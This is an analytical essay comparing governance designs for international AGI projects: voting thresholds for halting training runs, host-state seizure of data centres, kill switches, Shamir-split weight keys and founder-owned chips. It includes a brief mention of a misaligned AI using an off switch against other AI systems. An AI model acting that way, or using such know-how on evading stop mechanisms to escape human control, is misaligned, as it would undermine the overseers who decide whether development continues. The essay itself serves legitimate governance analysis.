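Suppose that six weeks into the larger run, which is due to last three months, tests on a saved copy suggest that the model is far better at breaking into computer systems than anyone predicted. The staff tell the Executive Director, who has overriding power over internal decisions and can stop the run with one instruction. The problem arises if the Executive Director decides to continue.

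The Scaling and Deployment Board could claim the right to intervene, since it and the Director of Security might be jointly responsible for ensuring that daily operations follow the Safety and Security Framework. Its claim would depend on what the framework contains. Petropoulos and colleagues want the laboratory to build on the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and OpenAI's required the company to slow development of Astra in August 2026. But they describe the laboratory's framework mainly in terms of deployment and security, and do not mention conditions for continuing a training run. Even if it contained a rule on stopping, the board's experts might have only an advisory role, and the Executive Director could dismiss the Director of Security.

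The governments' claim to a right to halt development rests on their power to replace the Executive Director. The Member Representative Board could threaten to do so, or appoint somebody who would stop a dangerous training run. But it would first have to find out about the danger, and a three-month run could begin and end between two quarterly reports. The Executive Director could also argue that a run, once approved, is a daily operation outside the board's authority. If replacing the Executive Director counts as a major decision, slightly more than a third of the votes could keep in office a director who refuses to stop the run.

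The Mission Alignment Board has the weakest claim. It could audit the decision and publish its criticism, which might embarrass the management but would not oblige it to act. Staff could also speak out, since Petropoulos and colleagues propose protection for whistleblowers and public disclosure about models still in training. These measures might alert the governments in time, but would give them no new authority.

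A minority that can prevent a training run may therefore be unable to stop one that has started. If the threshold is two thirds, members with 34 per cent of the votes can refuse to let a run start. Once it has started, members that want to stop it against the Executive Director's wishes may need 67 per cent. By then they would also know much more about the model, possibly including reasons for concern.

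The Executive Director should certainly be able to stop a run without asking anyone. A defender of the design could argue that governments are too slow to manage an emergency, so the decision to stop belongs with somebody on site. That is right about the first hour, but it doesn't justify denying everyone else the power to stop a run, especially since governments would hire the Executive Director to catch up with American companies and might judge the results by that goal.

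The Responsible Governance Plan could settle the matter. One of its triggers might be a score on a test of hacking ability, which would pause the run until the Member Representative Board votes to resume it. The states that want to continue would again need the supermajority. Petropoulos and colleagues do not propose this trigger, and their examples concern the release of models and internal security. The proposal is also inconsistent about who must approve the plan. In one passage the Member Representative Board and the Executive Director must both agree, and in another the board alone gives final approval. If both must agree, the Executive Director can veto a rule that would limit the director's own power.

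### What a host could seize

Juijn and colleagues call for 200,000 Nvidia GB200 units, spread over one to five campuses. They advise against more than five campuses because chips have to exchange data at high speed during training, which is inefficient over long distances. The project's researchers would work at a single hub, which could be in a different country from the chips.

Dividing the project among five campuses would offer limited protection, because a host that seized one could have enough compute for a serious AI programme of its own, even with only a fifth of the project's total. Juijn and colleagues calculate that a campus with 40,000 units could still train models on the scale that the leading companies were then working on. Each unit contains two AI chips, so the campus would have 80,000 chips, compared with more than 100,000 for GPT-6 Astra, though this comparison ignores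 differences between generations of chips.

The 2025 design keeps several compute hubs but puts the most sensitive research in a central facility. Partner institutions could take on projects that need less secrecy, so that more countries benefit. Centralizing the sensitive work is a sensible way to prevent leaks, but the country hosting the facility would then have the most valuable research to seize.

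The Centre's security plans have a similar effect. Juijn and colleagues use a scale from the research organisation RAND that grades defences by the attackers they can stop. The laboratory's upper tier would start at a level meant to defeat criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and move towards one that resists most operations by the best state hackers. This tier would also restrict access to model weights and store them centrally. Like MAGIC's precautions, these measures would do little against a host government, and central storage would leave it only one site to search.

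Both reports are concerned with foreign spies and with Europe's dependence on American technology, but neither discusses seizure by a host state. One research programme suggested by Petropoulos and colleagues would develop tamper-resistant hardware for verifying how people use AI chips. Such hardware might eventually help against a host state as well, but the institution's design does not rely on it.

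Some parts of the plan might unintentionally protect the project from seizure by a host country. If the researchers were in one country and a campus in another, a host that seized the campus would get the machines without the people who know them best. At first the laboratory would also publish its models openly, so a host would gain nothing by stealing those weights. Seizure would become more attractive as the models became more dangerous, because the laboratory would then license the weights to selected companies, and in the final stage keep them and run the models itself.

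### Why projects that are catching up say little about stopping

A later proposal, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), covers a halt in even less detail and contains no procedure for stopping a training run. It addresses "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI talent and resources but too little money to compete at the frontier alone. Its 29 authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hosts the memo.

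Abecassis and colleagues want rapid decisions and warn against the long search for consensus that has slowed earlier international projects. Governments would oversee the partnership, but its appointed leaders would have operational autonomy. It would have a few core facilities, fewer than the number of members. The proposal leaves the rest to the founding states to avoid pre-empting their sovereign choices, which is a fair reason for not drafting a charter. But it does call for fast governance, and rules for a halt could slow that down.

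The omission makes some sense for a project that is behind. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. If a European laboratory paused, the leaders would continue and the gap would widen. A laboratory that only repeats what others have done also has some evidence that its next step is survivable, because others have already taken it. The obvious danger for such a project is failure, and its designers worry more about bureaucracy and underfunding than about runaway success.

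This reasoning would no longer hold if the project succeeded. Abecassis and colleagues want to reach the frontier and perhaps surpass it, and the Centre has similar ambitions. At that point, no other developer would have tested equally capable models first. Both groups also want to try research methods that the leading companies have neglected, so even a less capable model might fail in unfamiliar ways. Governments would find it easier to agree on a right to halt at the beginning than after ten or twenty of them have spent billions and expect a return. This is a strong argument for the Centre's preset triggers, provided that one of them covers training. Other researchers would rather build an international inspectorate than a CERN, since inspectors could also restrain the leading companies.

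Abecassis and colleagues warn that a foreign provider of compute could tamper with a model or cut off access in a geopolitical crisis, so they want to keep computing inside the member states as far as possible. But a member state that hosts the machines would have the same physical access, and a dispute among the members could give it a motive to misuse that access.

They mention federated learning, in which several computing centres contribute to a shared training process while each keeps full control of its own data and equipment. Any state could then withdraw its own machines without anyone's permission, but not those of other states. The remaining centres might continue, so withdrawal would end one country's contribution but not necessarily the training run. The state that withdrew would also keep whatever copy of the shared model its centre had received.

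Both projects would also depend on the United States, which is outside them. Most of their chips would come from American companies, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge. The United States could refuse to supply more, but this would stop a project only slowly. Petropoulos and colleagues put the average life of an AI chip at four years, and a project could complete many runs in that time with the chips it already had.

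### The 2025 design in the four test situations

When most members want to stop and the host wants to continue, the members' options depend largely on whether a run has started. Before a run, they can refuse permission if they have more than a third of the votes. During a run, they have to persuade the Executive Director to stop it or find enough votes to replace the Director, and a host that has paid for all the data centres might be able to block the replacement. If the Executive Director did order a stop, the staff would carry it out, and the host would have to violate the laboratory's immunity to restart the machines. The stop would depend entirely on the staff obeying the order and the host respecting the law.

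A host that wanted to stop alone could switch off the campus on its territory, but the other campuses could continue if they had a recent copy of the weights. The members could then suspend the host for obstruction, though it might argue that it had paid for the buildings and could do as it liked with them. If the host had the central facility, its refusal would stop the most advanced work until the others rebuilt the facility elsewhere, which might take years. A worried host could use this power well, but the members that gave it the site would have accepted the risk that it might use the power badly.

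If the host seized the facility, it would get working machines and possibly usable weights, because the 2025 design has no remote switch and does not divide the encryption keys. The other members could suspend or expel the host, sue it in the EU's courts if it was an EU member, and recall their researchers. These threats would deter an EU member more than a distant neutral state, because EU members depend on one another for so much else. They would be less effective if the host's government believed the model it had seized would soon make it independent of its neighbours.

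A member without a data centre could not halt the project alone unless it held an unusually large share of the votes. It could vote against the next increase in scale, look for allies, ask the expert boards to examine its evidence, and make its objections public. It might also have some financial influence, because the Centre's budget covers only the first three years and a state could refuse to contribute to the next round. But Petropoulos and colleagues want long-term commitments, and point to the original CERN, whose members promise to pay for at least seven years. If the AI laboratory adopted the same rule, a member that became alarmed in its second year would have to keep funding the project through its seventh.

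## Intelsat for AGI: how its votes divide the right to halt

Intelsat was the consortium that built the first global system of communications satellites. Unlike CERN, it weighted its members' votes by investment, and the United States began with more than half of them. William MacAskill modeled a joint AGI project on Intelsat in the plan that Forethought published in January 2026. The plan is unusually specific about how it divides votes and which decisions need a supermajority. It does not list starting or stopping a training run among those decisions, so on a plain reading the American majority would decide both.

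### How Intelsat voted

In the early 1960s the United States trailed the Soviet Union in the space race but led in communications satellites, and could have built a global system alone. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, Hadshar (2025) attributes the US decision to involve other countries largely to the Cold War, since a shared system that also served developing countries would be a better propaganda victory. In 1964 the United States signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

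The text is in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Each member had votes equal to its quota, the percentage of the costs it paid. The American quota was 61.0 per cent. Britain had 8.4, France and West Germany had 6.1 each, and Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them. Hadshar gives the American share as 60.1 per cent, but the quotas in the treaty's annex add up to 100 only with 61.0. Later members could take at most 17 per cent in total, and the original members' quotas would shrink in proportion. New members therefore could not push the American share below 61 × 0.83, or about 50.6 per cent.

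The committee that governed Intelsat tried to act unanimously and, according to Hadshar, usually did. When it could not, a majority of the votes cast was enough for routine matters, so the United States could decide them alone. For fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and satellite launches, the members in favour had to hold at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member, which at first meant 73.5 votes in all. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 votes together, so the United States also needed some European support to pass these decisions.

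After 60 days without agreement, the required margin fell to 8.5 votes for decisions on the type of satellite, and on budget items, contracts and launches connected with the first global system. The three non-European allies had exactly that many. The Europeans could delay such a launch for two months but could not prevent it if everyone else wanted it.

A launch is probably the closest thing in satellite work to the start of a training run, and the United States could not order one without allies, even with its majority. The threshold also rose with the largest member's share. If the American share had grown to 70 per cent, an important decision would have needed 82.5 per cent, so the United States could not have escaped the rule by gaining more votes.

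Day-to-day control was more one-sided. COMSAT, an American company, cast the US votes and managed the satellites under general policies set by the committee. The US president appointed three of COMSAT's fifteen directors.

The definitive agreement was much less favourable to the United States. It dates from 20 August 1971 and took effect on 12 February 1973, according to the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971). Under *Article IX*, a page from the Japanese space agency JAXA, no governor on the board could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, and any excess was split equally among the other governors. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors holding two thirds of the votes or all but three governors, regardless of their share of the votes.

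That second route removed the American veto. On a board of 20, any 17 governors could approve a decision, so the United States needed three others to block one. If an AGI project adopted this rule for stopping a run, a nearly united membership could order a halt against the wishes of its largest investor.

Hadshar writes that all parties to Intelsat expected the United States' technical lead to shrink, and that the United States gave up long-term influence in return for a quick agreement and control of the early decisions, above all the choice of satellite. The same exchange would be riskier for the other members of an AGI project, because the early years may be when the project trains the models that somebody most wants to stop, before those members have gained more influence.

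### Members and equity

Forethought proposes nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, form the Five Eyes, an alliance that already shares secret intelligence. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the production of advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but it could join only as a non-founding member, because Forethought thinks China would then be more likely to take part. Other countries could buy in as non-founding members, and so could companies, which would receive a share of the profit but no votes.

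The project would allocate votes by ownership share, and the founders would invest in proportion to their shares. The United States would have 52 per cent, close to its guaranteed minimum in the early Intelsat, and the other eight founders would have 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that neither attack members nor try to train very large models without permission. The project would divide half of this equally among the countries and half by population. It would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to finance successive training runs.

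It is unclear whether the 10 per cent would carry votes. Forethought ties votes to equity, but it reserves seats on the board of governors for countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment and lists influence over decisions as a benefit only members have. Most recipients would be far below 1 per cent in any case. Even India, with some 18 per cent of the world's population, would receive about 0.9 per cent if about 190 countries were in good standing.

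The rule on seats could also exclude a founder. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15 per cent in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would have roughly 0.2 per cent and no seat. An equal split would give each of them just under 1.9 per cent, which is enough for a seat. Intelsat let small members combine their quotas and send a joint representative, and an AGI project could do the same.

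### Which decisions count as major

Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes. The main text of the plan also requires two thirds of the founders (six of the nine) to agree, but the draft treaty in the appendix omits this condition.

If the condition applies, any four founders can block a major decision, however few votes they have. Without it, even all eight smaller founders together cannot block one on their own, because their 15 per cent of the vote is less than half of what a blocking minority needs.

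Forethought lists nine major decisions in the draft treaty. Five concern the AI: which company develops it, what constraints apply to the values and instructions it follows, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and whether to hand the intellectual property to private companies. The other four concern the treaty and its parties: whether to exclude a willing member, whether a non-member is in good standing, how to amend the treaty, and how to enforce it.

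The list of major decisions does not include starting, stopping or resuming a training run. All other decisions go to a simple majority, so the United States could start or stop a run even if all the other founders objected. Everyone else together would have 48 per cent of the votes, too few to order a halt even if they were unanimous.

The omission may be an oversight. Forethought presents the plan as a best guess, "almost certainly off-base in the specifics", and as work in progress that its author does not expect to continue. Another member could also argue that stopping a run is a major decision even though it isn't listed, because the draft treaty introduces its list with the word "include", which suggests there may be others.

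But the draft has no rule for deciding whether an unlisted matter is major. If the board decided that by an ordinary vote, the American majority would control that decision too. Intelsat's definitive agreement had a procedure for a similar problem. The chairman ruled on whether a question was procedural or substantive, and two thirds of the governors present and voting, with one vote each, could overrule the chairman.

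Some of the listed decisions would let the smaller founders influence training indirectly, at least if the founders' condition applies. The choice of contractor is the most promising. If each contract covered a single run, each new run would need a new two-thirds vote, which four founders could block. If a contract lasted ten years, they could use this power only when the contract was awarded.

Deployment is also a major decision, so four founders could keep a finished model off the market. But they might not be able to stop the project from using the model in its own laboratory, because the draft treaty does not define deployment, and the project might not count using a model for AI research as deploying it. Such internal use could be more dangerous than selling access to customers, because it could speed up development of the next model.

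### When the United States would have two thirds by itself

If all the shares carry votes, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points to reach two thirds. The other eight founders have 15, so the nine together have 67 per cent, a third of a point more than they need. If the eight have equal shares and one votes against, the other founders have 65.1 per cent and need support from other members.

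However, shares that companies buy would carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the project left those shares out of the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent. It would then pass the two-thirds threshold without allies. It would reach that threshold once companies held 22 per cent, because 52 is two thirds of 78.

Companies could plausibly buy that much. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. At that price, 23 per cent would cost $230 billion, which large technology companies might raise more easily than governments that had just joined. The same thing would happen temporarily even if governments eventually bought all the shares, since nobody can vote with unsold shares.

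The table gives the American share of the votes under four assumptions about which shares count.

| Shares that count | United States | Everyone else | Does the United States have two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 52.0% | 48.0% | No |
| All except the 10 per cent for countries in good standing | 57.8% | 42.2% | No |
| All except the 23 per cent for sale, because companies have bought it or nobody has | 67.5% | 32.5% | Yes |
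| Only the founders' 67 per cent | 77.6% | 22.4% | Yes |

The last row may well describe the project's first years. Under the draft treaty, the United States could then make every major decision alone, including whether to amend the treaty.

The project could instead measure the two thirds against all the equity, whether or not it carries votes. While only the founders could vote, a major decision would then need 66.7 of their 67 points, so any founder with more than a third of a point, as nearly all have, could block it. The draft treaty's wording, "supermajority (⅔) vote share", could mean either this or two thirds of the voting equity alone, which would give the United States sole control at the start.

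The founders' condition in the main text would largely fix this, since the United States would always need five other founders. Intelsat's original formula would also work, because a major decision would need 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share. The United States would then still need allies even if its share rose to 67.5 per cent.

The nine founders would together have 67 per cent of the votes. One reader in the online discussion of the plan attributed that share to the Five Eyes alone, and objected that they could impose any major decision on everyone else. If the eight smaller founders had equal shares, the Five Eyes would have 59.5 per cent, about seven points too few for a major decision. They would also be one founder short of the six that the main text requires. But the reader was right that the United States could carry ordinary decisions against all the others.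 Under the draft treaty, it might not need the rest of the Five Eyes for major ones either.

### The scaling policy

A different part of the draft treaty could limit the American majority's control over training. AI development would have to follow a responsible scaling policy, which the members would adopt by a supermajority of the votes. These policies, such as OpenAI's preparedness framework, set out in advance what a developer must do when a model reaches a certain level of capability.

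Such a policy could contain automatic stops. For example, the project might have to test a saved copy of the model every two weeks and stop the training run if the copy could do most of the work of an AI researcher. Resuming the run might then require two thirds of the votes. If all the shares voted, the United States would need 14.7 percentage points from other members to resume, and without them the run would stay stopped even though nobody had voted to halt it.

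The United States would first have to agree to this clause, because no policy could reach two thirds without its 52 per cent. It might agree early, when no government yet knows whether it will be the one that wants to continue, but would be much less likely to once a promising run was under way.

The clause would also need protection against later changes. Forethought specifies how the members adopt the policy but not how they amend it. If amendments needed only a simple majority, the United States could delete the clause as soon as a model failed the test. The members would have to decide who carries out the tests, too. If the contractor did, the company paid to build the model would be deciding whether the work had to stop.

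Enforcing an automatic stop is harder still. If the United States kept a run going in breach of the policy, the other members would presumably have to vote on enforcement. That is a major decision requiring two thirds of the board's votes, so the United States could block it. The automatic stop would still put the United States clearly in the wrong if it continued.

The proposal also leaves open whether training could begin before the members adopt a policy. If it could not, holders of just over a third of the votes could delay the whole project. With all shares voted, the eight smaller founders would need about 18.4 percentage points from other members to do this, which is more than half of what those members could hold. If training could begin without a policy, the United States would have little reason to hurry the negotiations.

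### The case for an American majority

Forethought defends the American majority mainly as a condition of American participation. The United States leads in AI, and without a joint project it would probably develop AGI alone, through its companies or its government. A simple majority would also make most decisions faster, while the two-thirds rule would limit American power over the most important ones. In an overview of its work on the subject, Forethought calls the plan unusually feasible for an international AGI project and expects it to reduce catastrophic risk significantly compared with an American project.

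A simple majority is useful in an emergency because a halt that needs two thirds of the votes may take weeks to negotiate, and the training run may be over by then. Under this plan, the United States alone could order a halt as soon as it was convinced of the danger. A run would be much easier to stop than under the 2025 design for a European laboratory, but only if the United States wanted to stop it.

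The plan is also meant to create time for pauses. Forethought wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it gets far enough ahead to slow down at crucial points. This would bring AGI sooner, which Forethought accepts in exchange for more control over its development, including the ability to stop and start. *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a copy of the plan, gives one argument for this trade-off in a footnote. Once AI systems can do research themselves, they can do far more safety work than people do now, so an extra month after that point is worth more than a month before it.

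The argument has some force, but a lead only helps if the project uses it to stop. That decision would rest with the United States, which receives the largest share of the profits and has half of the machines on its territory, and therefore with whichever administration was in office. A cautious administration could halt a run and its successor could resume it, with no change in the evidence and no votes from other countries.

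### Why the other members might refuse

The same reader doubted that other countries would agree to such terms. China would want more say, and Europe had become wary of the United States, partly because of Greenland. Countries in South America and the Middle East would have their own reasons to distrust American control.

Forethought answers that countries outside the project would have even less influence if the United States built AGI alone, and at worst could lose all their power. *My favourite version of an international AGI project* concedes in a footnote that the plan underrepresents most of the world's population, but adds that it may be the best arrangement the United States would accept.

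This is a reasonable answer for a country that wants profits and access to technology, but a weaker one for a country that mainly wants to be able to stop a dangerous training run. A country in good standing would receive some of the profits and access to the models without investing anything. Members would get a larger share of the profits, the right to buy frontier chips, and influence over decisions, but their influence over training runs would be little more than the right to speak before the United States decided.

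The smaller founders could bargain for better terms. Forethought suggests that they form a coalition before they approach the United States, as the Europeans did before the Intelsat negotiations. Hadshar argues that they would be in a stronger position than the Europeans were in 1964, because the United States depends on allies for AI in a way it did not for satellites. The Dutch company ASML, for instance, builds chip-making equipment that nobody can currently replace.

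They would do better to ask that starting and continuing a training run become major decisions than to ask for this rule on stopping one. Adding "stopping a training run" to the list would make a halt harder, even though it sounds like a concession to them, because the United States would lose its power to end a run by itself but could still keep one going by itself. The next table compares the rules, assuming that all the shares vote and that six founders must agree to any major decision.

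| Rule | Votes needed to continue a run | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The plan as written | A simple majority, which the United States has alone | The United States alone |
| Stopping is a major decision | None, because the run continues by default | The United States with five other founders and 14.7 more points |
| Starting and continuing are major decisions | The United States with five other founders and 14.7 more points | The United States alone, or any four founders |

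The third rule would require the members to renew their consent at set points during a run. The United States would lose its guaranteed ability to continue, which it might not accept. The rule would also let four founders with less than 8 per cent of the votes between them stop a trillion-dollar project. That is a serious objection, although the main text already gives four founders the same power over deployment.

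The smaller founders might also accept poor terms at first in the hope of better ones later. Forethought treats its draft as an interim agreement, to be replaced within five years of AGI's development or in 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat's other members did get better terms after nine years, but they were negotiating with a country whose lead they expected to shrink. Hadshar acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to give up influence if its lead in AI grows. If AGI also made the country much more powerful, the other members would have little to offer when the new negotiations began.

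### The voting rules in three test situations

The United States would host half of the project's computing power, and other founders would host the rest. If the United States wanted to continue a run and most members wanted to stop, it would win the vote by 52 per cent to 48. If the scaling policy stopped a run automatically, the United States would need allies to resume it, but it could still block enforcement if it ignored the rule. The plan also gives the founders kill switches and parts of the encrypted weights, which might let them stop a run without winning a vote.

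Suppose instead that the host were a smaller founder, such as Japan, and wanted to continue a run that the United States wanted to stop. The American votes would be enough for a lawful order to halt. If Japan disobeyed, enforcement would need two thirds of the votes, but the United States would find those much more easily against Japan than the others would against the United States.

If the United States wanted to stop and most members wanted to continue, it could lawfully halt the whole project, including the data centres in other countries. The other members could not vote to resume, so the United States could make a pause permanent. It could also threaten a halt to get something else, such as a larger share of the profits. The other host countries might be physically able to continue on their own machines, but doing so would break the treaty.

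The rules for training outside the project make this power more troubling. Members could train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations only if the project approved the run and could verify that the model was not acquiring the ability to automate AI research to any meaningful extent. Approval is not on the list of major decisions either, so the United States could halt the joint project and use its majority to approve large runs by its own companies, as long as those runs met the verification requirement.

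Training runs below the limit would need no approval. The limit is a thousand times higher than the one in the MAGIC proposal, and 100,000 processors running at the speed assumed in that proposal would take more than nine months to reach it. Halting the joint project might therefore leave much advanced training unaffected, unless the project lowered the limit, which the American majority could also decide to do.

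No member except the host, the United States, could stop a run with its own votes. Canada, which would have about 1.9 per cent of the votes if the smaller founders had equal shares, would need only American support, but could not replace it with the votes of all the other members. This would prevent a small member from blocking a run to extract concessions. It would also mean that a small member's warning could lead to a vote to halt only if the American government believed it.

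Canada could have more influence before a run than during one. If only the founders could vote and the project measured the two-thirds threshold against all the equity, Canada could refuse to approve the scaling policy until it included an automatic stop. It could also refuse to pay for the next run. Under Intelsat's interim agreement, no member had to contribute beyond the original estimate of $200 million, but the others could cover its share of any extra cost and their quotas would rise accordingly. If the AGI project adopted that rule, Canada would lose some of its votes by refusing to pay.

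Canada might finally leave the project. Intelsat's members could withdraw at three months' notice, but Forethought's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. Canada's departure would embarrass the project and might encourage others to follow, but the run would continue and Canada would lose its seat on the board.

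## Intelsat for AGI: kill switches, split model weights and national chip ownership

Under the voting rules in Intelsat for AGI, the United States could continue a training run even if every other member objected. The proposal would also put half of the project's compute outside the United States, give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches, and split control of the encrypted model weights among the founders. If the United States rejects the kill switches, a footnote proposes that each founder instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them. Forethought chose these safeguards to deter the United States from seizing the project, but they would also change who can halt it.

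### The 1946 argument for spreading the plants

The idea of spreading dangerous facilities over several countries goes back to the first plans for controlling atomic energy. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal advised the American government on how to bring the technology under international control. Their plan, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations own and run the plants that produced material for bombs. Each plant would still be on some country's soil, and that country might seize it.

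To protect against a country seizing the Authority's plants, the consultants relied on a balance of locations, which they wanted to write into the Authority's charter. If one country seized the plants on its territory, others would have similar plants within their own borders and need not be at a disadvantage. The consultants did not expect guards to prevent a seizure, since a United Nations guard could be "little more than a token" against the host's own forces. The Authority would also keep its stocks small and, where practicable, in a form unsuitable for bombs. The consultants estimated that a country would need a year or more after a seizure to produce enough weapons to affect a war. Other countries would recognise the seizure at once and could use that time to prepare.

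This reasoning applies well to most of the founders in Forethought's plan. Suppose the eight smaller founders host equal shares of the half of the compute outside the United States, or 6.25 per cent of the total each. If Japan seized the data centres on its territory, the other founders would still have nearly 94 per cent of the compute.

It applies much less well to the United States. If the United States seized its half of the compute, the other half would be divided among eight countries on four continents, too far apart to work efficiently on one training run. The United States would also have its companies' data centres, which are outside the project. The draft treaty places the second half in one or more founding countries, so Canada, for example, could host all of it and match the United States more closely. But the project would then have two hosts able to seize a large working system.

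The atomic plan also gave the other countries time to respond to a seizure, but an AGI project might not if the seized weights could be used immediately. Encrypting the weights is the nearest equivalent to keeping uranium in a form unsuitable for bombs, because whoever seized them would still have to decrypt them. The AGI project has a slight advantage in that weights can be copied, so all nine founders can keep the same ones, while a kilogram of uranium can only be in one place.

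A seizure might also be harder to recognise. The project would contract out development, so the staff at an American site might be Americans working for an American company, and the US government could start giving them orders without sending in soldiers.

The consultants knew that the United States would keep an advantage as long as the main plants were on its territory. They told their American readers that the country would be in a favourable position if international control broke down during the transition. They expected this advantage to fade as the Authority built plants elsewhere. Forethought's draft treaty would preserve a similar advantage by reserving half of the compute for the United States until a definitive agreement replaces the treaty.

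Forethought defends the American half partly by arguing that it would make the project more attractive to the United States. It also says that electricity generally costs less there than in the other likely founding countries, and that supply would be easier to expand than in many of them. The 1946 consultants wanted security to mainly determine where dangerous plants went, and reserved competitive bidding for the safe ones. By that standard, cheap electricity is a poor reason to put half of an AGI project in the country most able to seize it, though the project's appeal to the United States is a harder reason to dismiss.

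### Who could use the kill switches

Under Forethought's plan, "leadership from all founding members" would have access to kill switches at the project's data centres. The switches would guard against American defection, for example if the United States took full control of the data centres after creating AGI. The plan does not specify whether each founder could use the switches alone.

If it does, the protection against seizure would be strong, because the United States would have to prevent eight governments from acting. But any of the eight could also end a run that everyone else had voted to continue. New Zealand, with perhaps 0.2 per cent of the equity, could overrule the United States, with 52 per cent. Suppose each of the nine founders has a 5 per cent chance per year of using the switches by mistake or as leverage, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so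 is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37 per cent, in the first year, and about 75 per cent over three years.

Giving every founder its own access to the kill switches could even help the United States seize the project, because the United States is a founder too. If the switches covered all the sites, it could disable every data centre abroad, including those in Japan and Germany. If it had also found a way to keep the switches at its own sites from working, it would have the only functioning half of the project, and the balance between domestic and foreign sites would be gone.

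At the other extreme, using the kill switches might require all nine founders to act together. This would protect very well against misuse, but if the United States seized data centres, it could prevent the others from using the switches on them by refusing to take part.

With a threshold anywhere from two to eight of the nine founders, the others could disable the American data centres without American consent, and the United States could not disable theirs alone. Forethought does not propose a threshold. Six of nine would match its rule for the weights, but any three of the eight smaller founders could then block a shutdown of the American data centres. The United States would need to persuade only three of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, all close American allies. With a threshold of four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could shut down the American data centres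 without the agreement of any of those allies.

The project would also have to decide how much a switch turns off. After a seizure, the other founders would want to disable the seized data centres and keep their own running. A safety halt has to stop the whole run. If one switch controls everything, the founders can't disable the seized data centres without stopping their own work. If each site has its own switch, a complete halt needs several shutdowns, and some founders might agree to only some of them.

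### Splitting the key to the weights

Forethought is more specific about the model weights. Unlocking them would take six of the nine founders, so any four could keep them locked. The United States and New Zealand would each count as one founder.

In a footnote, Forethought suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing, a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose that any two of three holders should be able to unlock a file, and that the key is the number 7. The project picks a line whose height is 7 at *x* = 0, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives the holders one point each, (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two holders can reconstruct the line and find the key, but one holder alone cannot, because a line through a single point can have any height at *x* = 0.

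For six of nine, the project would use a curve instead of a line:

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

Here *s* is the key, and the project chooses the other five coefficients at random. The first founder receives *f*(1), the second *f*(2), and so on. Any six of these values determine all six unknown numbers, including the key. With only five values, every possible key still fits. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so five holders cannot even narrow down the key.

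Splitting the encryption key would be more practical than splitting the weights. With Shamir's method each share is as large as the secret, and the weights of a frontier model may fill terabytes, while a key is only a few dozen characters long. The project could also keep the complete encrypted file at every site, so that no host could destroy the only copy. If it instead cut the file into nine pieces and gave one to each founder, all nine would have to cooperate to use the model, and any one of them could make it unusable by destroying its piece.

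To use a stored model, six founders must combine their shares of the key so that the machines can decrypt the weights. The machines have no usable model without the key, so four founders could prevent further training on an existing model, or keep a stopped run from resuming, by withholding their shares. They could not block a new run this way, because it begins with random numbers and there are no stored weights to decrypt.

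A refusal has no effect on a run that is already under way, even if four founders want to stop, because the machines have the weights in usable form.

The project could reduce this gap by encrypting each new saved copy as the machines produce it. With public-key encryption, the machines can lock a file using a key that cannot unlock it, while the founders divide the unlocking key among themselves. Large runs break down fairly often and restart from a saved copy, so four founders might get a chance to refuse within days. But the project is unlikely to want to consult six governments after every hardware failure, so it would probably let one consent cover all restarts for a set period, such as two weeks. A refusal could then take two weeks to take effect, and something in the machines would have to enforce the deadline.

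The gap also matters if a country seizes the project. Forethought gives the example of the United States taking over the project after it has created AGI. By then the project would presumably be running the model all day, for customers or its own research. The divided key would protect the stored copies, but the United States might get the working copy in an American data centre.

Any four founders could also destroy their shares rather than just refuse to use them. Without backups of those shares, the remaining five could never unlock the stored weights, and a model that had taken years to build would be permanently lost unless a working copy remained. The founders could agree to keep backups, but each one would be another thing for a government to steal.

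### Chips that each founder owns and can destroy

In the same footnotes, Forethought writes of the kill switches, "Plausibly, the US wouldn't stand for this." By the time a project had built AGI, much of the American economy might depend on its data centres, which foreign governments could turn off. The switches would also be a valuable target for hackers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes among its research questions how to protect an off switch from hackers, and from a misaligned AI that might use it against other AI systems.

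Forethought credits the researcher Lukas Finnveden with a version the United States might find easier to accept. Each founder would own a fixed fraction of the project's chips and could destroy its own chips at any time if it thought other countries were breaking the agreement. No foreign government could disable US-owned chips.

The effect of destroying chips depends on what fraction each founder owns, which Forethought leaves open. The table assumes that a run needs another three months with all the chips working when the eight smaller founders destroy theirs, and that training speed is proportional to the number of chips.

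| How the founders divide the chips | What the United States would have left | Time to finish the run |
|---|---|---|
| By location, with half in the United States | 50% | 6 months |
| By their equity, with 52 of 67 points for the United States | 77.6% | 3.9 months |
| Equally | 11.1% | 27 months |

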